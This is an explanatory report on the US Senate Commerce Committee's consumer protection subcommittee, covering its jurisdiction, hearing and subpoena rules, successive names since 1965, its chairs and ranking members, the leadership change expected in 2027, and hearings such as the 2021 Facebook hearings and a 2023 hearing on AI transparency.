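# The Senate Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee: history, jurisdiction and chairs

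## What the subcommittee is and what powers it has

The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy is one of six subcommittees of the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the "full committee"). It has had that name since February 2025. As of December 2026, its chair is Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Its ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party, is John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado.

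Most of the panel's oversight concerns two federal agencies and the companies they regulate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for the safety of consumer products. The panel examines how agencies and companies behave under existing laws, mainly by holding hearings. It has little other formal power; in practice, the full committee issues subpoenas and votes on bills.

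### Where its authority comes from

The Senate's standing rules divide subjects among full committees. Rule XXV assigns nineteen to Commerce, including the Coast Guard, highway safety, the Panama Canal and sports. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025) lists them all. The thirteenth, the regulation of consumer products and services, matters most for this subcommittee. It includes testing related to toxic substances (other than pesticides) but excludes credit, financial services and housing. No entry mentions privacy or data, so a hearing on companies that sell personal data presumably rests on the consumer services entry, or on broader ones such as interstate commerce and communications.

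The Commerce panel's name is easy to confuse with those of consumer and privacy panels on other Senate committees. The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments of the 119th Congress* lists a Subcommittee on Financial Institutions and Consumer Protection under the Banking Committee. The Judiciary Committee has one subcommittee on Antitrust, Competition Policy, and Consumer Rights and another on Privacy, Technology, and the Law.

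Rule XXV assigns subjects only to the full committee. The Commerce Committee decides how many subcommittees to have, what to call them and which subjects each one gets, usually when a new Congress (a numbered two-year term) begins. Under its rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), it also reconsiders its subcommittees whenever its chair changes. In January 2025, the 119th Congress opened and Ted Cruz of Texas replaced Maria Cantwell of Washington as chair. The committee went from seven subcommittees to six and merged some jurisdictions, moving the space program to the aviation subcommittee, as Eno Transportation Weekly's *Senate Commerce (Finally) Assigns Subcommittees for New Congress* reported. The full Senate does not vote on these changes, so a subcommittee can disappear simply because the committee's new leadership prefers a different arrangement.

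### How senators get seats, and who chairs

A senator must join the full Commerce Committee before serving on the subcommittee. *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (Greene 2024), a report from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how senators are assigned to committees. After an election, party leaders negotiate the size of each committee and its ratio of majority to minority members, which typically follows the makeup of the chamber. Each party then fills its own seats. For major committees like Commerce, the Republican Committee on Committees recommends names to Republican senators, and the Steering and Outreach Committee recommends names to Democratic senators. The Senate adopts the results by resolution, traditionally without objection. Until it does, the old committees stay in place and can act. In 2021 that interval lasted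 about a month.

The full Senate does not vote on subcommittee seats, and its rules contain no procedure for assigning them. Some committees let members choose in order of seniority, and others leave the choice to the chair. Commerce's rules specify neither method, and provide only that subcommittees start afresh under a new chair and that seniority on a particular subcommittee will not necessarily count.

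The chair always comes from the majority party, so every subcommittee changes chairs when control of the Senate changes. Within the majority, seniority mostly determines who becomes chair. Republicans go by seniority on either the subcommittee or the full committee. Democrats have long gone by seniority on the full committee, but they also limit how many subcommittees one senator can lead, so that everyone gets at least one. This allows much less senior members to lead subcommittees. Hickenlooper leads the Democrats on the consumer panel although five of its other six Democrats, all but Lisa Blunt Rochester, outrank him on the full committee.

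The roster for the 119th Congress, which the full committee published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*, has eight Republicans and seven Democrats:

| Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee), chair | John Hickenlooper (Colorado), ranking member |
| John Thune (South Dakota) | Amy Klobuchar (Minnesota) |
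| Deb Fischer (Nebraska) | Brian Schatz (Hawaii) |
| Jerry Moran (Kansas) | Ed Markey (Massachusetts) |
| Todd Young (Indiana) | Tammy Baldwin (Wisconsin) |
| John Curtis (Utah) | Ben Ray Luján (New Mexico) |
| Shelley Moore Capito (West Virginia) | Lisa Blunt Rochester (Delaware) |
| Cynthia Lummis (Wyoming) | |

Cruz and Cantwell are also members ex officio, because the full committee's chair and ranking member belong to all of its subcommittees. Counting them, the subcommittee has seventeen members, and the Republican margin is still one seat. The full committee has 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats.

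The subcommittee's fifteen regular members make up more than half of the full committee, and all fifteen also sit on the telecommunications subcommittee, so the panel is hardly a small group of specialists. The written rules are a fairly loose guide to subcommittee seats and chairs. Seven of the fifteen (Thune, Young, Capito, Hickenlooper, Schatz, Baldwin and Blunt Rochester) have seats on four Commerce subcommittees, although the Senate rule that Greene describes allows three. Republican rules also bar the chair of a major committee from chairing a subcommittee unless the party's senators grant a waiver, yet Cruz chairs one subcommittee at Foreign Relations and another at Judiciary, according to the U.S. Senate list.

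### Hearings and subpoenas

The committee rules in the Congressional Record date from the 118th Congress (2023–24). The subpoena rule for the 119th, printed in the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (updated November 2026), matches the earlier one word for word. According to the survey, committees also tend to readopt most or all of their old rules. The rest of the current rules are therefore probably close to the 2023 text, though there may be small changes.

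That text does not require a subcommittee to get permission before holding an ordinary hearing in Washington or inviting witnesses to one. An invitation has no legal force, so a witness can decline it. Those who accept must file a written statement at least 24 hours ahead. If a witness misses the deadline, the subcommittee's chair can hear the testimony anyway, refuse it, or skip the opening statement and go straight to questions. A single senator is a quorum for taking sworn testimony, so a hearing can go ahead with only the chair in the room. Any member of the full committee may sit in. The subcommittee can also vote to close a hearing to the public for a few specified reasons, including to protect certain trade secrets.

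The subcommittee does need approval from both the chair and the ranking member of the full committee to hold a field hearing (one away from Washington) or to broadcast a hearing. In theory, either Cruz or Cantwell could therefore keep one of Blackburn's hearings off television.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Senate Rule XXVI authorizes both committees and subcommittees to issue subpoenas, but the Commerce Committee's Rule V gives this power to the full committee's chair, who needs the ranking member's approval. The chair can proceed without that approval if the ranking member has not objected within 72 hours of notice, excluding weekends. If the ranking member objects, the full committee can still authorize the subpoena by a vote.

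Some committees give their subcommittees more power to issue subpoenas. At Banking, a subcommittee's chair can subpoena a witness with the agreement of the subcommittee's ranking member, or the subcommittee can do so by majority vote. The Congressional Research Service marks the committees whose rules explicitly cover subcommittee subpoenas, and Commerce is not among them. The more natural reading of Rule V is that Blackburn would have to ask Cruz for a subpoena, though one could argue that the consumer panel keeps some subpoena power under Rule XXVI.

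In early 2025 Cruz sought the authority to issue subpoenas alone. Leonard (2025), in *Republicans question giving Cruz broad subpoena power*, reported that fellow Republicans had concerns. The dispute was partly over whether Cruz could force technology executives to testify without Cantwell's consent or a committee vote. The White House also opposed the idea, according to a Punchbowl News report that NY1 (2025) cited. The committee still had no rules for the new Congress in late June, and Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) gave this dispute as the likely reason. It is unclear when the committee adopted its rules, since the Congressional Research Service treats every rule in its survey as dating from the start of the Congress. The rule for the 119th Congress keeps the old wording, so Cruz did not get the change.

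Cruz worked within the existing procedure. In March 2025 the full committee gave notice of votes on three subpoenas, to the technology company Bonterra, the diversity-training consultancy NewPoint Strategies and the Massachusetts Port Authority. Before any vote took place, all three agreed to supply documents. "Even the threat of subpoenas works," Cruz told the committee, according to NY1. A subcommittee chair who cannot put a subpoena to a vote has much less leverage.

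### Marking up and reporting bills

A markup is a meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to report it, or send it to the Senate. Commerce holds its markups in meetings it calls executive sessions. It can report a bill only if a majority of the full committee's members are present, including at least one from the minority party. Proxies do not count toward that majority. With the current membership, the committee would lack a quorum if all 13 Democrats stayed away, even if every Republican attended.

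The same quorum applies to a vote on a disputed subpoena. In 2025, Cruz lacked the quorum to vote on an authorization, according to *Cantwell Criticizes Improper, Partisan Subpoenas Sought by Chair*, a statement from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

The Commerce Committee's rules do not forbid subcommittees to mark up bills, but they make no provision for it either. The rules of the Senate's health and labor committee, printed next in the Congressional Record, set a quorum for a subcommittee to order a bill reported and let the committee's chair take a bill back from a subcommittee that is too slow with it. The Commerce Committee would probably want similar rules if it expected its subcommittees to mark up bills.

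In practice, too, only the full committee appears to hold executive sessions. In its account of the 118th Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee counts 51 hearings by "the Committee and its subcommittees" but attributes all 11 executive sessions to the committee. The table of contents lists executive sessions under the full committee and under none of the seven subcommittees.

The agendas of those sessions include plenty of consumer protection business. In July 2023 the full committee took up the Kids Online Safety Act, a children's privacy bill and a bill on disclosing ticket fees. A year later it took up a bill on hotel fees and another directing the CPSC to write a safety standard for the lithium-ion batteries in small electric vehicles. The full committee also held the hearing for three FTC nominees and one CPSC nominee on 20 September 2023, and it considered all four again at its executive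 session on 18 October.

The 119th Congress looks no different so far. In March 2025 the full committee acted on the Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act, which would have the FTC write disclosure guidelines for products with hidden cameras or microphones, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Two Nominations and Multiple Cruz-Led Bipartisan Bills*. At another session that October, the full committee approved several bills by voice vote and two nominees by 15 to 13, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances ROTOR Act, PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025*. These are only examples, so the evidence is weaker for the 119th Congress than for the 118th, but it seems fairly clear that Commerce subcommittees do not mark up bills in practice.

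The consumer protection subcommittee's role on a bill is limited to holding a hearing on the bill's subject. Its members then vote on the bill in the full committee, where they make up a majority.

### Three kinds of record

Since the bills go through the full committee, they are a poor way to trace the subcommittee's work. Three other kinds of record are more useful. The subcommittee's successive names and published statements of jurisdiction (the subjects and agencies it may take up) show what the full committee assigned to it, but not whether it acted on those assignments. Membership lists show who led it and when, and which party had the majority, but not what a chair did with the post. Hearings are the best evidence of how the subcommittee spent its time, but they are weak evidence of its influence because they end without a decision.

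## How its name and jurisdiction changed, 1965 to 2026

The Commerce Committee has had a consumer subcommittee for about sixty years, under at least eight names. Some name changes came with new responsibilities, but most left the subcommittee's work largely unchanged.

### The Subcommittee on the Consumer

Warren Magnuson, a Democrat from Washington, chaired the full committee from 1955. It had four standing subcommittees at first: aviation, communications, surface transportation, and merchant marine and fisheries. The committee added a consumer subcommittee about ten years later. The National Archives' *Guide to Senate Records* places its creation in the 89th Congress (1965–66) in one passage and lists it as a standing subcommittee "since 1966" in another. These dates are compatible, but it is unclear whether the subcommittee existed in 1965. The earliest hearings in the catalogue of The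 Online Books Page took place in August 1966, which fits the later date, though the catalogue is incomplete.

The subcommittee left only about two feet of records from 1966 to 1968, mostly reference material. The National Archives recommends the files on individual bills and the papers of Michael Pertschuk, a committee aide, for research on the committee's consumer work in those years, which covered subjects like cigarette labels and truth in packaging. Much of that work may therefore have happened outside the new subcommittee.

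Product safety was one of the panel's first subjects. In August 1966 it held two days of hearings on a bill to ban hazardous toys and any household articles that a warning label could not make safe. The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1967) records its hearing on 1 March 1967 on S.J. Res. 33, a joint resolution to establish a commission of that name. Congress created a permanent regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), in 1972. By 1975 the subcommittee was holding oversight hearings on the CPSC, and in March 1976 it spent two days on the nomination of S. John Byington to chair the agency.

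The panel covered many other subjects in its first decade. The Online Books Page lists hearings on fish inspection and less hazardous cigarettes (1967), breakfast cereals (1970), pyramid sales (1974) and the universal product code, the basis of the supermarket barcode (1974). The panel held joint hearings on subjects that other committees also covered, including antitrust enforcement, with a Judiciary subcommittee, and food safety, with a health subcommittee.

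In 1977, S. Res. 4 reorganized the Senate's committees and renamed the Committee on Commerce the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee gained the nonmilitary space program and gave up river and harbor improvements, according to the National Archives guide. The Rule XXV entry on regulating consumer products and services probably dates from the same resolution, although the guide's short account does not mention it. If so, the Senate was giving the full committee formal jurisdiction over work its subcommittee had been doing for more than ten years. The subcommittee had also held hearings in 1973 on a Truth-in-Housing Act, although the Rule XXV entry excludes housing.

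### The names

At first the subcommittee's name varied. The National Archives uses "Subcommittee on the Consumer", while the titles of printed hearings use "Consumer Subcommittee", "Subcommittee for Consumers" and "Subcommittee on Consumers". The last two appear in the 93rd Congress (1973–74). Later names are longer and more stable.

| Years | Congress | Name | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–76 | 89th–94th | Subcommittee on the Consumer, with variants | Hearing titles and archival guide |
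| About 2003–04 | 108th | Consumer Affairs and Product Safety | Old encyclopedia entry, unconfirmed |
| Probably 2007–08 | 110th | Consumer Affairs, Insurance, and Automotive Safety | Later lists of former names, unconfirmed |
| 2009–14 | 111th–113th | Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Insurance | Archived committee page and FTC testimony |
| 2015–18 | 114th–115th | Consumer Protection, Product Safety, Insurance, and Data Security | Archived committee pages |
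| 2019–20 | 116th | Manufacturing, Trade, and Consumer Protection | Archived committee page |
| 2021–24 | 117th–118th | Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security | Committee reports |
| Since February 2025 | 119th | Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy | Committee announcement |

The table doesn't cover 1977 to 2002 or 2005–06. Finding the names for those years would mean checking the title pages of printed hearings. The name for 2003–04 comes from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article *United States Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation*, which is weak evidence.

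The evidence is better from 2009 on. In December 2010, the Senate Commerce Committee's website menu listed a subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Insurance. Mary K. Engle, an associate director at the FTC, testified before a subcommittee of that name in the 113th Congress (2013–14). The subcommittee very likely kept the name in the 112th Congress, which fell between the two.

The three most recent changes, in 2019, 2021 and 2025, all came when the full committee had a new chair. When Cantwell stayed on as chair for a second Congress in 2023, the consumer panel kept its name. The full committee had seven subcommittees in late 2010, six in 2019, seven in 2021 and six in 2025.

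New chairs say little about why they choose particular names. In 2019 Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Announces Subcommittees and Chairmen* that he had reorganized the committee's six subcommittees to "exercise oversight more effectively". He cited a new subcommittee on security as an example, but gave no reason for combining consumer protection with manufacturing and trade.

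Cantwell restored "product safety" to the title two years later. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chair Cantwell Announces Subcommittee Leadership for the 117th Congress*, she spoke of protecting consumers with "the strongest possible safety standards", but she was describing all the subcommittees, so the remark doesn't show why she restored the words.

### What the published statements cover

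The Senate Commerce Committee has also published short statements of the subcommittee's responsibilities, which are available for four recent Congresses. The statement for the 114th is on an archived committee web page, *Consumer Protection, Product Safety, Insurance, and Data Security*. The committee reused that wording for the 115th and wrote a new statement for the 116th. The statement for the 118th is in the committee's report on its activities, published in June 2025, after that Congress had ended.

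| Subject or agency | 114th and 115th (2015–18) | 116th (2019–20) | 118th (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product safety and the CPSC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Property and casualty insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sports | Yes, amateur and professional | Yes | Yes, including oversight of the US Olympic and anti-doping bodies |
| Personal data | Mentioned as a growing part of commerce | Data privacy, security and protection | Consumer privacy, data security and international data transfers |
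| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Yes | No | No |
| Product liability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturing and workforce development | No | Yes | No |
| Department of Commerce | No | Manufacturing and trade matters | Functions within the Secretary's office |

The subcommittee's core jurisdiction hardly changed over these ten years. All the jurisdiction statements include the FTC, the CPSC, insurance and sports. Sports has never been in any of the known titles, but the committee's report for the 118th Congress lists a resolution congratulating a Little League baseball team from Lake Mary, Florida, under this subcommittee.

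The clearest loss was the highway safety agency, which regulates vehicle safety and fuel efficiency. The statement for 2015–18 lists the agency, but the one for 2019–20 does not. Defense Daily reported in 2019 that Wicker's new Subcommittee on Transportation and Safety would cover the Department of Transportation. The highway agency is part of that department, so jurisdiction over it probably moved to the new subcommittee.

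The subcommittee gained manufacturing in the same reorganization and lost it two years later. When Cantwell announced her structure in 2021, the committee had not yet posted the details of each panel's jurisdiction. Working from the panels' titles, Rittenberg, in *Senate restructures science, commerce subcommittees*, expected manufacturing to go to the new Subcommittee on Oceans, Fisheries, Climate Change, and Manufacturing. That was correct at least by the next Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the 118th lists both the Commerce Department's manufacturing bureaus and workforce development under the oceans panel.

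The subcommittee's jurisdiction over personal data is harder to trace because the wording changed so much. The jurisdiction statement for 2015–18 mentions the exchange of "sensitive personal information" but does not use the word "privacy". The next statement uses it, although the subcommittee's title for 2019–20 mentions neither privacy nor data. By the 118th Congress, the subcommittee's jurisdiction also included international transfers of personal data.

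Some of the smaller differences may reflect drafting. The 2015–18 text reads like an introduction for the public and explains what each agency does, while the later texts are closer to lists. The earlier text omits product liability, but that is weak evidence that the panel lacked jurisdiction over it before 2019.

There seems to be no formal statement of the panel's jurisdiction for the 117th Congress (2021–22). The Senate Commerce Committee's report on that Congress describes what the panel did but doesn't set out its responsibilities. The report places two national privacy bills, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act and the SAFE DATA Act, "under the subcommittee's jurisdiction". It also describes the panel considering bills on dressers that tip over, small batteries that children swallow, and equal pay for American athletes. Privacy, product safety and sports were therefore all part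 of the panel's jurisdiction. The report's account of the panel doesn't mention insurance or product liability, but they probably stayed, since both are in the formal statements before and after this Congress.

Some online reference articles put the 2019–20 description of the panel's jurisdiction under its 2021–24 name. Readers would wrongly conclude that the panel still covered manufacturing and workforce development in 2023.

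Even the genuine statements do not fully describe the panel's work. The committee's report on the 118th Congress lists a bill on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for health plans, under the consumer subcommittee. The statement a few paragraphs earlier does not mention drugs or health care. The bill presumably counted as consumer affairs, a category broad enough to cover almost anything people buy.

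### The 2025 renaming

In February 2025, the committee dropped "product safety" from the consumer subcommittee's title, added "technology", and changed "data security" to "data privacy". Neither the committee's announcement nor Eno Transportation Weekly, which compared the old and new subcommittees, gave a reason for the new name. The committee also abolished one subcommittee, Tourism, Trade, and Export Promotion. Eno guessed that Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, had wanted a tourism panel to chair and had less say once her party lost its majority.

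Other parts of the 2025 reorganization moved subjects between subcommittees. The Maritime Administration, for instance, went from the surface transportation panel to the one responsible for the Coast Guard. Eno reported no such transfer into or out of the consumer panel.

No statement of jurisdiction for the 119th Congress seems to be publicly available to settle the matter. Eno wrote that the Senate Commerce Committee's leaders had announced jurisdictions as well as members, but the committee's announcement contains only the subcommittees' names and rosters. The committee's web page *Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy* contains the title of a hearing on sports integrity but no description of the panel's responsibilities. The committee's general page lists consumer matters, technology, product safety and insurance among the subjects its six subcommittees oversee,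 without assigning them to particular subcommittees. The committee may well have a fuller statement that it has not published.

Product safety most likely stayed with the panel after leaving its title. No other current subcommittee has consumer products in its title, though the surface transportation panel's includes "safety" alongside freight and pipelines. The consumer protection panel has also kept subjects that its title omitted. The 2019–20 title didn't mention product safety either, but the statement for those years still gave the panel both the subject and oversight of the CPSC. Insurance dropped out of the title in 2019 and was still in the statement for 2023–24. The change might still reflect priorities, because a chair has some reason to put favored subjects in the title, but that is a weaker claim.

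Adding "data privacy" to the name probably changed even less. Privacy had been in the panel's published jurisdiction since 2019, so the committee was updating the title to match work the panel already did. The panel presumably kept data security too, since it would be odd to give one panel the rules on collecting personal data and another the rules on protecting it.

"Technology" is the hardest word to interpret, because it could cover anything from a smart doorbell to a research laboratory. Until 2021 the committee had a Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet. Rittenberg pointed out that its jurisdiction was mostly telecommunications, despite the word "innovation" in its name. "Technology" in the consumer panel's title could be similarly misleading.

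The word "technology" in the panel's name now most likely covers artificial intelligence (AI), which the panel was already working on under its old name. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the 118th Congress credits the panel with work on AI transparency and on scams that use AI, although neither its title then nor its statement of jurisdiction mentioned AI or technology. The report also lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act among the panel's work. That bill is against publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. The panel could evidently take up AI because it already dealt with fraud and deceptive practices.

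The new title also does not give the panel sole control of AI. In *Lummis Announces Key Commerce Subcommittees for 119th Congress* (2025), published by her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said that her three subcommittees deal with "the impacts of AI", among other things. They are the consumer panel, the science and manufacturing panel, and the telecommunications panel, and she did not say which would handle what. The full committee can also handle AI itself, as it did in the 118th Congress with a hearing on AI and privacy.

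Most likely, the consumer panel handles AI products that deceive or harm their users, and the science panel handles research and industrial policy. Some subjects, such as safety testing of AI models before release, would fit either panel, and the full committee's leadership probably decides which one takes them.

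## Who has led it, and the change due in January 2027

Since 2019, four senators have held the subcommittee's two top posts: Jerry Moran, Richard Blumenthal, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The chair will change again because Democrats take control of the Senate on 3 January 2027. Blackburn is also about to leave the Senate to become governor of Tennessee.

| Congress | Senate majority | Chair | Ranking member |
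|---|---|---|---|
| 89th–115th (1965–2018) | Varied | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 116th (2019–20) | Republican | Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) | Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) |
| 117th (2021–22) | Democratic | Richard Blumenthal | Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) |
| 118th (2023–24) | Democratic | John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) | Marsha Blackburn |
| 119th (2025–26) | Republican | Marsha Blackburn | John Hickenlooper |
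| 120th (2027–28) | Democratic | Undecided | Undecided |

The row for 2019–20 is based on a roster that was on the Senate Commerce Committee's website in November 2020. The roster doesn't list when leaders started, so Moran and Blumenthal may have held their posts before 2019.

Seven senators sat on the panel in all four of these Congresses: Republicans Blackburn, Moran and Todd Young, and Democrats Tammy Baldwin, Amy Klobuchar, Ed Markey and Brian Schatz. The majority never had more than a one-seat margin among regular members, and in 2021–22 each party had six because the Senate was split 50–50.

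### Why the posts changed hands

In January 2021 Democrats gained control of the Senate, and Blumenthal moved up from ranking member to chair. Blackburn became the ranking member, although she had been a senator for only two years. Moran, the outgoing chair, stayed on the panel as an ordinary member, as did John Thune, whose name comes before Blackburn's on the 2019–20 roster. The rosters don't show whether Moran gave up the top Republican post or lost it.

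The 2023 handover was unusual because Democrats kept their majority. Blumenthal left the Commerce Committee and therefore its subcommittees. He joined the homeland security committee and became chair of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Under current rules, that subcommittee's chair can issue a subpoena just by notifying the ranking member, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The chair of the consumer protection subcommittee has no comparable power, so Blumenthal may well have seen the move as a promotion, though that is a guess.

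Hickenlooper had not been on the consumer panel in 2021–22 and joined it as its chair. Five Democrats who had served under Blumenthal (Klobuchar, Schatz, Markey, Baldwin and Ben Ray Luján) stayed on the panel but did not take the post. Hickenlooper was junior to all five on the full committee, so the Democrats' limit on how many subcommittees one senator can lead probably helped him.

The 2025 handover is the simplest. Republicans had won back the Senate in the November 2024 elections, and Blackburn and Hickenlooper swapped posts.

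Blumenthal and Blackburn both served as ranking member before becoming chair, which gave them time to learn the job. Blumenthal was ranking member for at least one full Congress. Blackburn spent two years as an ordinary member and four as ranking member, opposite two different chairs. Hickenlooper was chair first, for two years, and has since spent two years as ranking member. If he becomes chair again in 2027, he will know the panel much better than he did the first time.

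### What the leaders wanted from the panel

The membership lists give very little indication of what these senators wanted to do. When the Senate Commerce Committee announced its subcommittees in February 2025, it quoted Cruz and Cantwell but neither Blackburn nor Hickenlooper. Cruz spoke of jobs, travel and safe communities, and Cantwell of protecting consumers "while fighting to keep costs low for families". Both were describing the work of all six subcommittees and did not set out an agenda for this one.

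Blumenthal and Blackburn, two of the three most recent chairs, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act together in February 2022, when they were the panel's chair and ranking member. Children's online safety was evidently a priority for both, which is a reason to expect less change from one chair to the next than the party labels suggest.

It is harder to say how much any chair shaped the panel's work, because the full committee's chair controls the votes on bills, and events such as a product recall or a data breach can put a subject on the agenda no matter who leads the panel. The rosters also don't show whether a senator asked for this panel or took what more senior colleagues had left.

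### What the 2026 elections settled

Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats on 3 November 2026 and will have at least 54, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). They take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Blackburn would lose the chair then even if she were staying in the Senate.

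Blackburn won the Tennessee governorship with 45.5 percent of the vote to 43 percent for Jerri Green, a Democrat on the Memphis City Council. She must resign from the Senate to take office, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). Hickenlooper won a second term against Mark Baisley, a Republican state senator, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat John Hickenlooper wins reelection to U.S. Senate from Colorado* (2026).

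The panel is also losing at least one Democrat. Klobuchar won the race for governor of Minnesota, according to *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026).

### Blackburn's departure and her successor

Blackburn has indicated she will keep her Senate seat until she becomes governor, according to the Associated Press' *Hegseth is not under consideration as jockeying begins for Tennessee Senate seat* (2026). Motycka, in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn’s Senate Replacement*, expects her to resign moments before her inauguration on 16 January. Tennessee's governor fills Senate vacancies, so if Blackburn left much earlier, the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, could choose her successor.

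*Marsha Blackburn's final four* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 9 November that Blackburn had a shortlist of four for her Senate seat but had not announced a choice. Representative Tim Burchett has said publicly that he wants the seat. Whoever gets it will serve until voters fill it in the November 2028 election, according to Taylor and Skinner. The Associated Press gave January 2031, but that is when Blackburn's own term ends, so the 2028 date is more likely to be right.

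The new senator will not inherit Blackburn's place on the consumer panel and would start at the bottom in seniority, so Republicans are unlikely to make that person the ranking member. Moran is an obvious candidate because he has led the panel before and is still on it. However, he chairs the aviation subcommittee and may prefer to stay on as its ranking member. Deb Fischer and Young also sit on the consumer panel, but they chair the telecommunications and surface transportation subcommittees and may likewise prefer to stay on those.

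### Who might chair the panel next

Hickenlooper is the most likely next chair, although there seems to have been no announcement. He is the panel's senior Democrat now, he has chaired it before, and he will still be in the Senate. K&L Gates notes that a committee's minority members typically stay on when their party takes the majority, so he will probably remain on the Commerce Committee, but that doesn't guarantee him this post.

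A more senior Democrat could still claim the panel, or Hickenlooper could take a different one, as Blumenthal did in 2023. Two of the Democrats who outrank him are less likely to compete for it, because Klobuchar is leaving and Jenner & Block expects Schatz to become majority whip, the party's second-ranking Senate leader.

Cantwell will probably chair the full committee. She is its ranking member and chaired it from 2021 to early 2025, and Jenner & Block notes that seniority has historically counted most in choosing committee chairs. OPB's *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026) describes Democrats from Oregon and Washington as well placed for roles overseeing transportation, among other subjects. That could refer to Cantwell or to Rick Larsen of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee.

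Democrats may have about the same majority on the full committee that Republicans have now. Republicans currently hold 53 Senate seats and 15 of the committee's 28 seats. If the committee stays the same size, a proportional share for 54 Democrats would also be about 15.

Blackburn could formally remain the subcommittee's chair for some days after 3 January, until the Senate adopts new committee assignments. In 2021 the assignments were long delayed while the parties negotiated how to run an evenly split Senate, so the process should go faster with a clear majority.

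The subcommittee posts may take longer to fill. The full committee announced its subcommittee rosters on 24 January 2019, 17 February 2023 and 20 February 2025. If the next roster follows a similar schedule, Blackburn will have left the Senate before it comes out, and will go straight from chairing the panel to the governor's office.

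## What its hearings show about how the jurisdiction was used

Of the last three chairs, Richard Blumenthal concentrated on children and social media, John Hickenlooper on AI and data security, and Marsha Blackburn on ticket sales and sports betting. All of these subjects fit within the subcommittee's jurisdiction, which is broad enough that the chair's interests seem to have influenced the choice of hearing topics more than the subcommittee's title did.

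| Subject | 117th (2021–22) | 118th (2023–24) | 119th (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children online | Five hearings in 2021 | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| AI | None confirmed | Transparency (September 2023), fraud (November 2024) | None confirmed |
| Data security | None confirmed | One hearing (May 2024) | None confirmed |
| Ticket sales | None confirmed | None confirmed | One hearing (January 2026) |
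| Sports | None confirmed | None confirmed | Betting (May 2026), possibly doping |

The table is probably missing some hearings, so it can't be used to count them. The Senate Commerce Committee's online list labels some hearings "Subcommittee" without naming the subcommittee, and it gives the AI fraud hearing no label. The committee's page for the consumer protection subcommittee lists only the hearing on sports betting.

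None of the confirmed hearings was mainly about product safety or oversight of the FTC and CPSC, which are central to the panel's jurisdiction. The full committee has handled some of that work. In April 2026 it questioned the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and commissioner Mark Meador, according to VanDruff's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. In June it scheduled a nomination hearing that included the CPSC.

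### Blumenthal and the Facebook hearings

In May 2021 the panel held a hearing on children's privacy and manipulative marketing. Senator Marsha Blackburn, then the ranking member, helped lead it, according to her office's *Data Privacy*. The Wall Street Journal began publishing its articles on Facebook's internal research that September, so the panel had taken up children's online safety before the scandal made it an obvious choice.

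The witness at the best-known hearing, on 5 October 2021, was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents and given them to The Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission. She testified that Facebook's products harmed young users' mental health and helped dangerous misinformation spread, and that the company knew about the harms from its own research but put profit first. She called for a dedicated federal regulator and for platforms to be legally responsible for how their algorithms rank posts. Senators from both parties praised her.

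The panel had questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, five days earlier. Executives from Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube testified on 26 October, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on 8 December. Senators could ask Mosseri about research that Haugen had made public, which made it harder for him to answer in generalities. The companies seem to have appeared without subpoenas.

### Hickenlooper on AI and data security

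Hickenlooper's hearing on AI transparency on 12 September 2023 had four witnesses. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance and Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council represented industry groups. The others were Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University and Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video.

Espinel wanted a law requiring companies to assess the effects of high-risk AI systems. Krishnan wanted standard documentation for AI models, and Gregory wanted labels showing how an image or video was made without revealing who made it. The following July, Hickenlooper introduced the VET AI Act, which did not become law. It would have directed a federal standards agency to write voluntary guidelines for outside audits of AI systems.

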